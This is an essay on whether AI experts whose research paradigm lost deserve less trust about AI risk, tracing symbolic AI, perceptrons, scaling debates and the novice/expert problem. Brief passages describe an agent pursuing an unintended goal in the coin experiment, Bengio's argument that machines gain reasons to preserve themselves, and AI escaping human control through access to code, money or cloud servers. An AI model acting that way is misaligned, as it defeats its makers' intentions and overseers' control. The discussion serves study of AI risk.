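# Should an expert who backed the wrong approach to AI be trusted less about AI risk?

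## The question and the argument for discounting

Since the 1950s, artificial intelligence researchers have disagreed about what intelligence requires and how to build it, and the camps have competed for money, students and credibility. A paradigm is a broad approach with its own methods and its own view of what intelligence requires. Many people spent whole careers on one paradigm, or said in public that a rival would fail. Some of them now also give warnings or reassurances about AI risk, the chance that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm, including by acting against its makers' intentions. Should a listener trust them less on risk because they backed the wrong approach to AI?

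Symbolic AI builds systems out of explicit symbols and rules that people write. A medical program might hold a few hundred rules like "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis", plus a procedure for chaining them together. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) gives a rival camp's summary of the view behind this approach, but a fair one. On this view, step-by-step reasoning is the essence of intelligence, so researchers should design the symbols and the rules of inference by hand. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, made the strongest version of the claim when they held that a system for manipulating symbols has the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligent action. Anyone who accepts the word "necessary" has also predicted that a machine that does not manipulate symbols will never achieve general intelligence.

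A neural network is a system of simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections from data. Deep learning uses many layers of these units. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths so that the network does slightly better next time. In a network for images, the first layers may learn to detect edges and later layers to combine them into faces, without a programmer writing a rule for what a face looks like. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that today's general-purpose AI is based on deep learning.

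Scaling means improving neural networks mainly by using more computation, more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. Its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion and wrote noticeably better text. An expert can believe in neural networks without believing in scaling. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, compared GPT-2 with GPT-3 and then warned of "fundamental deficiencies" that scaling alone would not overcome. They were right about neural networks, but it is less clear whether they were right to doubt scaling. Developers now get a growing share of their improvements from further training after the initial stage and from extra computation at the time of use, as well as from size.

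A paradigm bet is a public or career commitment to the claim that one paradigm will succeed or another will fail. Thirty years of laboratory work can count as one, and so can a forecast in a newspaper.

### Testimony and argument

Suppose a professor tells a neighbour that advanced AI will probably escape human control. The neighbour can weigh the professor's reasons or just rely on the fact that a professor believes it. The second option relies on testimony, a statement that counts as evidence because an expert made it, apart from the argument given for it.

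Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, separates the two with a story about a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each of whom asserts something surprising about rocks. On bare assertion, a listener might believe the geologist at 90% and the boy at 10%. Now both produce full technical cases with references. The cases are equally good and the references check out. Most of the geologist's lead disappears. The explanation is causal: if a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. A listener who sees only the expert's belief has to reason backwards along that chain, from the belief to the probable existence of good arguments, and from there to the truth. A listener who already has the arguments can skip the first step. In symbols:

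P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Statisticians call this screening off. (The textbooks that Yudkowsky recommends on it are by Judea Pearl, who happens to be one of the experts in dispute here.)

Having backed the wrong approach to AI affects only the "expert" term in that equation. It can make the expert's belief weaker evidence that good arguments exist, but it can't make a good argument bad, so pointing to an expert's career doesn't answer their argument about AI risk.

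But the equation holds only for someone who has the whole argument and can judge it. Yudkowsky concedes that in practice authority never loses all its weight, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence, and judging even a single step may require intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. The first reader to comment on the essay objected that people rarely give their full technical case, and that what they publish is often a small fraction of what convinced them. That objection seems to apply to AI risk. Most listeners can't check the technical steps, and the experts haven't written all of them down, so listeners rely heavily on testimony.

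### Three questions inside "AI risk"

"Is AI dangerous?" is too coarse a thing to ask an expert. Bengio, Clare and colleagues treat loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, as a product of what the systems can do, what they tend to do and where people deploy them. Experts disagree widely about its likelihood, and some, as the security association ASIS noted in a summary, call it implausible. A listener who wants to know where they disagree has to ask separately:

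- How capable will AI become, and how soon?
- Will it pursue goals that its makers did not intend?
- Will people keep control of it?

An AI can develop unintended goals without anyone's malice. In an experiment that Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Whether people keep control of an AI depends partly on decisions that have little to do with its intelligence, such as whether to let it run code, move money or rent computing power. A customer-service chatbot has fewer ways to escape control than an agent with access to cloud servers.

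Experts who seem to contradict each other are often answering different questions on this list. In June 2023 Rudyard Griffiths interviewed four scientists for the Canadian outlet The Hub, just before they debated whether AI poses an existential threat. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thought it did not, and her reasons addressed each question on the list. She said that the systems of the day had no desires or agency, that she saw no sign of AI soon becoming autonomous enough to replace people, and that layers of institutions protect society against sudden shocks. Yann LeCun's reasons were mainly about goals and control. He said people will build machines without a drive to dominate, and won't build machines they can't make safe. Yoshua Bengio also addressed goals, arguing that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. But he had changed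 his mind about the danger because of recent progress from more computing and data, which is a point about capability.

A paradigm bet is in the first place a bet about capability. It concerns which kind of machine will be able to do what.

### A footnote about Pearl and Mitchell

The clearest statement of the argument for trusting such experts less is in a footnote to *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a LessWrong post. The post begins with a friend of its author who had found the case for AI risk unconvincing until Geoffrey Hinton spoke out. The question is whether the friend was right to give one person's opinion so much weight.

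The author gives two reasons for listening to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. The first is that each has worked on deep learning for thirty or forty years. This earns them only the credence due to any expert in the field, and they know less about the details of the newest models than the people who build them. The second is that they backed neural networks early in their careers, when symbolic AI was dominant, and stayed with them through a dry period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. The author gives them extra weight for this, as "AI researchers whose predictions were accurate."

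The footnote applies the same logic to experts whose approaches did less well. It says that, before hearing any arguments, a listener should discount Pearl, who worries about AI, and Mitchell, who doesn't, relative to the three pioneers. Pearl's approach was Bayesian networks, which are graphs of probabilistic dependence, and Mitchell's was genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by variation and selection. The author writes that neither has come anywhere near the capabilities of deep learning. One could object that neural networks also looked like a failed approach for years. The author replies that they lacked enough computing power for about fifteen years, and that a similar shortage probably isn't holding back the other approaches.

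The two examples are useful because the discount applies to one worried expert and one unworried one, but they are a weaker illustration of defeated symbolic AI. Pearl led the work in the 1980s that let machines reason with probabilities. Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) presented him as one of the field's sharpest critics, and his complaint by then was that machines could not reason about causes. It is also not obvious how far his approach has failed. He told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he had had to reconsider his proof that observational data can't answer causal questions, because the text that language models learn from may itself contain causal information. He still thought that ChatGPT was drawing resources away from "the correct way of doing AI".

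The post's author then takes back a fair amount of the credit given to the winners. Hinton was drawn to neural networks because brains have them, but the networks probably succeed because of the rich, high-dimensional way they represent data, so the pioneers may have been right for the wrong reason. A commenter found this too harsh, arguing that the pioneers copied the brain because it is capable, and they got capable machines. The author replied by citing an interview in which Hinton traced his alarm to his work on a brain-inspired learning method. During that work he realised that backpropagation, the standard and rather un-brainlike method, was going to be better. If that account is right, the warning that moved the friend came from Hinton's discovery that he had himself been wrong on a narrower question, which learning method would work better.

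The pioneers also failed to foresee the pace of the last few years, like nearly everyone else. The author concludes that "there are no real experts in this domain," at least none comparable to the physicists who predicted what an atomic bomb would do. Still, the author thinks the friend discounted the pioneers too heavily. Listeners should give the pioneers more weight than most other sources, but give any single expert on AI risk less weight than they would in most other fields. Giving the pioneers more weight doesn't favor only one side, since LeCun rejects the worry that Hinton and Bengio share.

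### The argument in premises

A discount is a reduction in the weight a listener gives to someone's testimony. Spelled out, the reasoning behind the footnote goes like this:

1. The expert made a paradigm bet and lost it.
2. Losing such a bet is evidence of poorer judgment.
3. The expert uses the same judgment on AI risk, or else the expert's claim about AI risk rests on the view that lost.
4. Listeners should weight testimony by how reliable they expect it to be.
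5. So listeners should discount the expert's testimony on AI risk.

Premise 3 can hold in either of two ways. The first is carry-over, which is how well good judgment on one kind of question predicts good judgment on another. The second is dependence, which is how much a claim about AI risk rests on the expert's mistaken claim about which approach to AI would work. If an expert says "AI is no danger because neural networks will never reason," dependence is a reason to discount his view even if his judgment is otherwise superb.

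The argument for discounting is stronger than you might expect from its resemblance to a personal attack. Nobody can score forecasts of an AI catastrophe in time for the score to be useful. But which approach to AI would work is one of the few large questions about the field's future that events have more or less settled, and the people who answered it had decades to think and their careers at stake. If their answers aren't evidence of their judgment about AI, it is hard to see what would be. A listener who can't follow the technical arguments still has to weight the speakers somehow, and having been right seems like a better guide than fame or fluency.

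Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, makes a similar argument about Yudkowsky, who is worried about AI and whose record is in dispute. He urges readers to defer less to Yudkowsky's probability of doom while still reading his arguments. He admits that he picked out the bad predictions and says that a fuller survey would look better. This admission matters for lost bets in general, because a track record includes all of a person's past claims that can now be checked, right and wrong. A lost bet on an AI paradigm is only one of those claims, and critics tend to notice it precisely because it went badly.

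Most objections target a single premise. Against premise 1, a defender can say that the contest isn't over, since the leading approach has changed before, or that the expert never bet against neural networks. A researcher can work on Bayesian networks without predicting that neural networks will fail. Even Bengio, LeCun and Hinton want neural networks to acquire abilities that the symbolic programme sought, such as deliberate reasoning and knowledge that breaks into reusable pieces. A symbolic researcher who said only that machines would need those abilities has not clearly been proved wrong.

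One objection to premise 2 is that the winners were lucky, or right for the wrong reason, as the LessWrong author partly suspects. Another is that it seems to penalise boldness. One commenter told Garfinkel that in new fields "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that people with clean records have often made no big claims.

The objection to premise 3 is that building AI and judging its dangers are different skills. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares AI researchers who comment on safety to an expert on cement who is asked where the emergency exits should go. He is criticizing established researchers who doubt the risk, but the comparison applies equally to those who affirm it. It also weakens the case for giving extra trust to experts who backed the right approach as much as the case for discounting those who backed the wrong one. The dependence route doesn't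 cover every argument about risk either. For example, the strength of Mitchell's point about resilient institutions doesn't depend on whether genetic algorithms became the dominant approach.

Hardly anyone rejects premise 4. Yudkowsky's equation limits its reach, because the more of an argument a listener can check, the less there is left to discount. The LessWrong author's remark that there are no real experts also makes the conclusion matter less, because if everyone's testimony deserves little weight, giving one person's even less changes little.

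The strength of the conclusion also depends on what "discount" means. To discount Pearl's word is to give it less weight, and none of the four premises supports giving it no weight at all. A discount also needs a baseline. In the footnote, Pearl and Mitchell get less weight than the pioneers. Garfinkel uses a lower baseline. He wants Yudkowsky's estimates to count for no more than those of any other smart person who has spent a long time on the subject. The general public is a lower baseline still. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener gives a pioneer's word three times the weight of a member of the public's. Cutting Mitchell's weight from three to two is a discount, but her word still gets twice the weight of a member of the public's. Cutting it below one would take a much stronger version of premise 2. Someone who never made a bet has shown neither good judgment nor bad, so her losing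 bet would have to reveal judgment poor enough to outweigh decades of knowing how these systems work.

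## What was bet, and what was lost

The argument for trusting an expert less starts from the factual claim that they bet on an approach to AI and lost. Whether that is true of a particular person depends on what they committed to, and AI researchers have made four rather different kinds of commitment.

The mildest bet is choosing what to work on, which can turn out badly but isn't a claim that could be false. Bernard Widrow, an engineer at Stanford, built neural networks in the early 1960s and then moved into signal processing, where his learning rule worked well in antennas and telephone systems. Olazaran (1991) writes in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that Widrow went to a neural network conference in 1986 after two decades away. When a speaker mentioned that Widrow had done the same thing in 1963, he had to raise his hand and introduce himself, because nobody in the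 room knew him. He had left the field without saying that it would fail. People choose topics because there is funding, because the work suits their talents, or because enough colleagues are already working on the favoured approach.

A forecast can turn out to be false, but a scorer has to check exactly what was predicted. In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) that machines had not replaced a single radiologist. That isn't quite what Hinton forecast, since a program can read scans better than a doctor without taking her job. Rivals often change the claim in this way when they score each other's forecasts. The scorer also has to know that the forecast is genuine. In 1970 *Life*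 magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a leader of symbolic AI, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

A bolder commitment is to claim that a certain kind of machine can never do a certain task. A single counterexample refutes such a claim for good. Newell and Simon made this kind of claim when they called symbol manipulation "necessary" for general intelligence.

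They also used the word "sufficient", which is a different type of claim because it means that one ingredient is enough. Hinton made the same type of claim for the other side when he told an interviewer in 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything." A failure proves little against such a claim, since a defender can always say that more of the ingredient was needed. A machine that succeeded with only that ingredient would settle the question, but hardly anyone has a reason to build one.

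On this count, the LessWrong footnote about Pearl and Mitchell mentions two choices of topic and no lost bet.

### The perceptron and exclusive-or

The oldest and best documented of these disputes was over the perceptron, an early neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt that the US Office of Naval Research announced in 1958. His Mark 1 machine had 400 input units, 512 middle units with fixed connections to the inputs, and 8 output units whose connections it could learn. One Oklahoma newspaper ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". Rosenblatt also had a theorem that if any setting of the adjustable connections solves a task, the learning procedure will find one. Minsky, who had known Rosenblatt since high school, didn't believe the theorem at first. It turned out to be correct, and he then began to wonder about the tasks that no setting solves.

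The simplest such task is exclusive-or. A unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and it should fire when exactly one of them is on. A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and fires if the sum is above a threshold θ. So the weights w₁ and w₂ have to meet four conditions:

- Both inputs off, so the unit must stay silent: 0 ≤ θ
- Only x₁ on, so it must fire: w₁ > θ
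- Only x₂ on, so it must fire: w₂ > θ
- Both inputs on, so it must stay silent: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. More training can't help, because no weights satisfy all the conditions.

Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, a weight of 1 from each input, and a weight of −2 from the hidden unit. With one input on, the output unit receives 1 and fires. With both on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and does not fire. The impossibility result is correct, but it applies only to networks without a hidden layer that can learn.

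In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert proved more general limits on machines like Rosenblatt's, in which each middle unit is connected to only a small part of the retina. To determine whether the number of active points is odd or even, such a machine would need at least one middle unit connected to the entire retina. (Exclusive-or is this problem with two points.) To determine whether a figure is in one piece, the number of points a middle unit must be connected to grows without limit as the retina grows. An ordinary computer program can easily do both tasks.

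Rosenblatt's side was largely unimpressed. His colleague David Block pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either, and Rosenblatt was trying to model human perception. Neural network researchers already knew about these limits and regarded the single-layer machine as a first step. Widrow thought the book was good mathematics about machines his group had moved on from long before.

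Minsky and Papert wrote very little about networks with more layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem. They had some reason for pessimism, because nobody knew how to train a hidden unit. When a single-layer network gives a wrong answer, it is clear which weights to change. With a hidden layer, the error may come from any of the units between input and output, and researchers in the 1960s had no good way to work out how much each unit had contributed.

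The theorems in *Perceptrons* (1969) are still true. Minsky and Papert also bet against many-layered networks, and they were wrong, since all of today's leading AI models are networks of this kind. They had labelled the bet as intuition and asked others to test it, but many readers came away thinking that they had proved it.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that Minsky and Papert's hunch came to be read as a proof because of the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own funding and authorities. By 1969 most of the people who could have answered them had left neural-network research. Widrow had moved to signal processing, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute was building a symbolic robot. Rosenblatt kept working, but his funding was shrinking. An official from the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran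 that his agency could offer forty or fifty thousand dollars, while the defence agency ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or millions, and that Rosenblatt never got money on that scale because he wasn't promising practical applications. American science funding was also tightening overall. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

Olazaran holds that technical superiority never explains why a scientific controversy ends, since the two sides are arguing about which approach is superior. That seems too strong, because the exclusive-or proof would hold no matter who had the funding. But his account fits the hunch about many-layered networks well, since the field dropped them even though no experiment or theorem counted against them in 1969.

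### Winters and revivals

An AI winter is a period when funding and interest collapse, either for AI as a whole or for one paradigm. Bender (2026) gives the usual explanation that researchers promise too much and funders lose patience. She adds that the name reflects the point of view of the people who wanted the money. If the usual explanation is right, a winter is evidence that researchers overpromised, and only indirect evidence about which paradigm is correct.

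Historians disagree about when the AI winters happened. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a very critical report on AI for the British government's science funders, and popular histories often date a first winter for the whole field from it. The historian Thomas Haigh rejects this in *There Was No "First AI Winter"*, published in Communications of the ACM. His best evidence is that membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership doesn't measure funding, and the field could have grown in America while it shrank in Britain. Still, symbolic AI as a whole was plainly not collapsing when its rival, neural networks, was.

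Symbolic AI's own collapse came later. In the 1980s companies and governments poured money into expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as a large set of rules. Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM describes this as a government-funded bubble whose bursting began the real AI winter, a slump of two decades. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the market crashed because expert systems needed specialised hardware and couldn't compete with cheap desktop computers. This was a commercial failure, so a symbolic researcher could reasonably deny that it refuted the approach. A better test is Cyc, a project by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat to write down common sense by hand. By 2017 it held 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules, and was nowhere near general intelligence. A defender can still reply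 that Cyc needs more rules, because anyone who claims that one ingredient is sufficient for intelligence can always say there hasn't been enough of it yet.

Meanwhile, neural networks had come back. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train hidden units. Their units respond smoothly instead of switching on and off, so a small change in any weight changes the error only slightly. The algorithm measures the error at the output, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Their network learned exclusive-or after seeing each of the four cases 558 times. Papert wondered whether to be more impressed that it had learned at all or that it had taken so long.

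Larger networks were more persuasive. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built NETtalk in a summer. It learned to pronounce English text with 95% accuracy on its training words and 78% on new text from the same speaker. A commercial program with handwritten rules still did better, though it had taken years to develop. One of the first conferences on neural networks drew 60 people in 1985, and another drew 1,500 two years later.

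Minsky and Papert did not concede in the 1988 edition of their book, where they asserted that many-layered networks "will be no more able to recognize connectedness than are perceptrons." This is wrong about what such networks can compute, because with enough hidden units they can compute any yes-or-no function of a finite retina. It has held up better as a claim about what networks learn easily from examples. The assertion counts more heavily against Minsky and Papert than their 1969 hunch does, because by 1988 they had seen hidden units learn and no longer called their view intuition.

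Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a deeper objection in the same year. Anyone who can think that Mary loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Mary, because thoughts have parts that can be recombined. A symbol system guarantees this because it can put the same symbols into different slots. A network has only units that excite or inhibit each other through weights, and that design allows it to have one thought without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks either fail to explain thought or merely provide the hardware on which a symbol system runs. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that a network's thoughts do have parts, which are patterns of activity that vary with context. For example, the pattern for coffee in a cup may differ slightly from the pattern for coffee elsewhere.

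Language models now routinely recombine the parts of sentences, though no programmer gave them slots for symbols. If Fodor and Pylyshyn meant that networks would never do this, they were wrong. But their argument also let them describe any network that does it as the hardware for a hidden symbol system. On that reading, no network's success could prove them wrong, so they haven't lost the bet, but they deserve no credit for that.

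The revival didn't last either. IEEE Spectrum recounts that by the 1990s neither symbolic AI nor neural networks were fashionable among academics, because both seemed to have failed. AI researchers turned towards probability, and Haigh, in a third column for Communications of the ACM, stresses that neural networks did not drive that turn at first. The researchers who stayed with neural networks had small computers and small datasets, and for some years they had few results.

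In the annual ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories, and a program made an error when the right label was not among its five best guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep network with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning network used the learning method of 1986 with more layers, about 1.2 million labelled photographs and fast graphics chips. Its success is good evidence for the LessWrong author's view that neural networks had mainly lacked computing power.

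In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI turned the role of computing power into a formula. They measured a language model's loss, a number that is high when the model is bad at predicting the next word. As long as data and computation keep pace, the loss L falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

L ∝ N^(−0.076)

Making a model ten times larger multiplies its loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, a fall of 16%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 16%. These gains are small for the cost, but the pattern held across models of enormously different sizes, so developers could now forecast a larger model's loss before paying to train it. They couldn't use the formula to forecast which abilities a given loss would bring.

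### The same people at three dates

A listener who wanted to trust the winners would have trusted different people in different decades.

| Claim | 1975 | 1995 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt: networks of simple units can learn to perceive and more | Lost; the money is gone | Partly recovered, but out of fashion | Won |
| Minsky and Papert: adding layers is sterile | Looks right | Wrong in the laboratory, though few people mind | Wrong |
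| Newell and Simon: symbols are necessary and sufficient | The leading view | "Sufficient" looks doubtful after expert systems | "Necessary" looks wrong too, unless networks secretly use symbols |
| Pearl: machines should reason with graphs of probabilities | Not yet made | Ahead | Behind |

The last row raises a problem for the LessWrong footnote, which gives Pearl's views less weight than Hinton's because of how their approaches have fared. In 1995 the same reasoning would have given Hinton's views less weight than Pearl's. Careful observers did no better at predicting the result. In 1991 Olazaran thought it was clear that this time the controversy would not end with the rejection of either side. By 2022, according to Marcus, almost all research investment had moved to deep learning.

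The verdict about which paradigm is ahead could change again, because it depends on money, fashion and the price of computing. A new method might displace today's networks by 2040, and Hinton would then seem to have backed an intermediate stage. But no later event can restore Minsky and Papert's hunch that many-layered networks are sterile, or the claim that a network can't learn to recognise objects in photographs, because existing machines refute both. The verdict on the hunch is therefore more secure than the 1975 verdict on Rosenblatt, which rested on an absence of results.

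Premise 1 is therefore secure for people who said it was impossible for machines to do something they now do. For someone who merely worked on the approach that is currently behind, it establishes little more than that their work is out of fashion.

### The bet against scaling

Few researchers now bet against neural networks themselves. The current dispute is about whether scaling them is enough, and Marcus is the best-known doubter. In his Nautilus essay, he proposed a hybrid in which networks learn patterns and symbols handle abstract reasoning, though the essay is often remembered as a claim that deep learning was finished. He thought deep learning would be a small part of trustworthy AI.

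Part of the essay describes the AI systems of its time. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus also described a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by about three to one. Both reports were accurate, and later progress doesn't make them false.

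The essay's forecast was easier to prove wrong. Marcus wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits" and cited research in which larger models improved little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also argued that Kaplan's formula, like the long trend in computer chips, was an observation that might stop holding, and that predicting words is not the same as understanding them.

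The forecast has done badly. By late 2026, systems with large neural networks at their core were proving long-open conjectures in mathematics and finishing programming jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. They could search the web and combine what they found, which Marcus had listed among the things GPT-3 could not do. They could also do arithmetic, which he had written was still a struggle for deep learning on its own. Anyone who expected these weaknesses to persist in large language models has lost that bet. Marcus did hedge with "may" and "perhaps", but he titled the article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" and can't expect people to remember only the hedges. He has a better defence on truthfulness, since leading models still sometimes state falsehoods with confidence.

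It is much harder to say whether Marcus was wrong that scaling would not be enough, because developers didn't rely on scaling alone. They added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They also let models search through several lines of reasoning before answering, and gave them tools such as calculators, programming languages and proof checkers. Programming languages are clearly symbol-manipulating systems. Marcus had already counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a hybrid because it combined a network with a tree search from the symbolic tradition. By that standard Marcus was right, because a language model that writes and runs a short program to check its sums is also a hybrid.

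A defender of scaling would answer that this gives him too much credit. Nobody wrote down the model's knowledge of the world in symbols, as Lenat did, and the network itself learned when to use the calculator. People also use calculators, which doesn't show that their brains contain one. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of computation, so it can look like another form of scaling, but it gives the model a new kind of feedback that more text would not have supplied.

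In principle, one could settle this by testing systems without some of their tools or training. If a network solves nearly as many problems without its tools, the symbolic parts were a convenience. If a much larger network with only the old kind of training falls far short, size wasn't enough. But companies have little reason to spend a fortune on a giant model while leaving out improvements they know work, so the pure version of the scaling claim may never be tested.

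Doubt about scaling was also the majority view among researchers. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a survey in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level general AI. If the progress since then refutes Marcus on sufficiency, it refutes them too, and a discount that falls on three quarters of the respondents does little to help a listener choose among them. If it doesn't refute them, it doesn't refute Marcus on this point either. (The question also left "current approaches" undefined. A respondent might or might not have included reinforcement learning and tools.)

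The researcher Carla Zoe Cremer had looked into the reasons behind such doubts in 2021. She interviewed 25 experts, collected 40 limitations of deep learning, and traced the experts' disagreements to five open questions, about abstraction, generalisation, explanatory models, planning and intervention. Her list is useful for scoring experts' bets. An expert who told her that networks couldn't plan well was describing the networks of the time, and made a paradigm bet only by adding that networks never would, or not without some further ingredient. Critics who search old interviews for failed predictions can easily mistake such descriptions for bets.

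Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, accept that outsiders have reason to defer to experts on whether present methods can keep scaling up. But they argue that the wider dispute, over whether AI will transform society, depends mostly on assumptions about history, such as how far ahead one can sensibly predict and whether technological progress keeps accelerating or levels off. An expert can lose the technical bet on scaling and still hold those assumptions, whether or not they are right.

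### What failed predictions did to the field

The lost bets also changed what researchers were willing to talk about. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who is worried about extinction, assumed when he entered the field that his colleagues had good reasons for not being worried. After ten years he decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Krueger (2023), in *Facing AI extinction*, argues that several cycles of hype had come to nothing by 2012, so most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had narrowed their ambitions to particular tasks, such as driving. When outsiders raised the danger again, he says, researchers were too quick to dismiss it as science fiction, often without knowing the arguments.

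This is one participant's impression, and he has a side in the dispute. But a review of old AI forecasts by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) supports the first half of it. The review puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and finds that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier over-optimism. That lesson was sensible at the time, since human-level AI was not close in 1980 or 1995. Krueger adds that people who learn not to predict something may also stop thinking about its consequences. If he is right, the field's long silence was weak evidence that AI was safe, because many of the researchers who said nothing had never considered the question.

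In a later memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls that Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, broke the field's silence in 2013 when he began to warn about loss of control. Deep learning researchers, Krueger's part of the field, dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" man, for "good old-fashioned AI". They discounted his views for the same reason the footnote gives about a decade later. The press preferred to ask Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, whose approach was winning, and all three played the danger down. Krueger suspects that they were less inclined to ask whether progress was good because their method was finally starting to work. Anyone who trusted them in 2014 would have been reassured, but Hinton and Bengio have since changed their minds. Krueger doesn't mention any forecast by Russell that deep learning would fail. Krueger's colleagues seem to have assumed that Russell had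 bet against it because of the kind of work he was known for.

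## How a listener may weigh experts who disagree

Krueger's colleagues were specialists who could have read and judged Stuart Russell's arguments. Most people who hear Hinton and LeCun disagree about AI risk can't judge their arguments. Under Premise 4, they should weight testimony by how reliable they expect it to be. This principle is hard to dispute, but a listener can only follow it if she can estimate reliability without already knowing who is right.

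Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave this problem its standard form. A novice hears two people who both claim expertise and who contradict each other. She has no opinion of her own on the subject, or none that she trusts enough to test them with. A juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses is in a similar position, and he can still find out whether each was really at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman looks for similar checks on experts and lists five kinds of evidence:

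- the arguments that each gives for her own view and against her rival's
- how many other experts agree with each
- what qualified third parties think of them, including the degrees and posts they have awarded
- their interests and biases
- their track records

He thinks track records may be the best of these. The other four are easier to find, but each has problems when the subject is AI.

### Debates, numbers, prizes and motives

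A novice usually can't check the premises of an expert's argument, but she can watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that a well-coached speaker can give the same impression without knowing more. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outperform experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

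Counting heads works only if the heads are partly independent. Goldman shows this with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener has already taken account of expert X, who believes hypothesis H, and then learns that expert Y believes it too. Y's agreement multiplies the ratio by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

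If Y copies X, both probabilities are 1 and the agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y follows X 80% of the time whether or not H is true, because the ratio of the two probabilities is still 1. Krueger's early trust in his unworried colleagues was like this, since he would have trusted them just as much if AI had been dangerous. A thousand researchers who reason like that provide little more evidence than the first of them.

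Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because institutions certify people who have mastered what those institutions consider fundamental. Credentials are therefore a poor guide to which paradigm is right. The Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has gone to researchers on different sides of the dispute, so a listener cannot use it to choose between them. Minsky won it in 1969, the year *Perceptrons* came out. Newell and Simon won it in 1975, Pearl in 2011, and Bengio, Hinton and LeCun in 2018.

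Experts' interests affect how much weight their claims deserve. Goldman cites research on reports about new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI, a company scientist has a reason to reassure people, while a group funded by donations for AI safety has a reason to alarm them. Someone who backed the losing approach may want to belittle the method that won, and someone who backed the winner may not want to hear that it is dangerous, as Krueger suspects of the pioneers. Here, as Levy says of climate science, each side accuses the other of bad incentives, and an outsider can't easily tell whose incentives distort their views more.

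### An eclipse for AI risk

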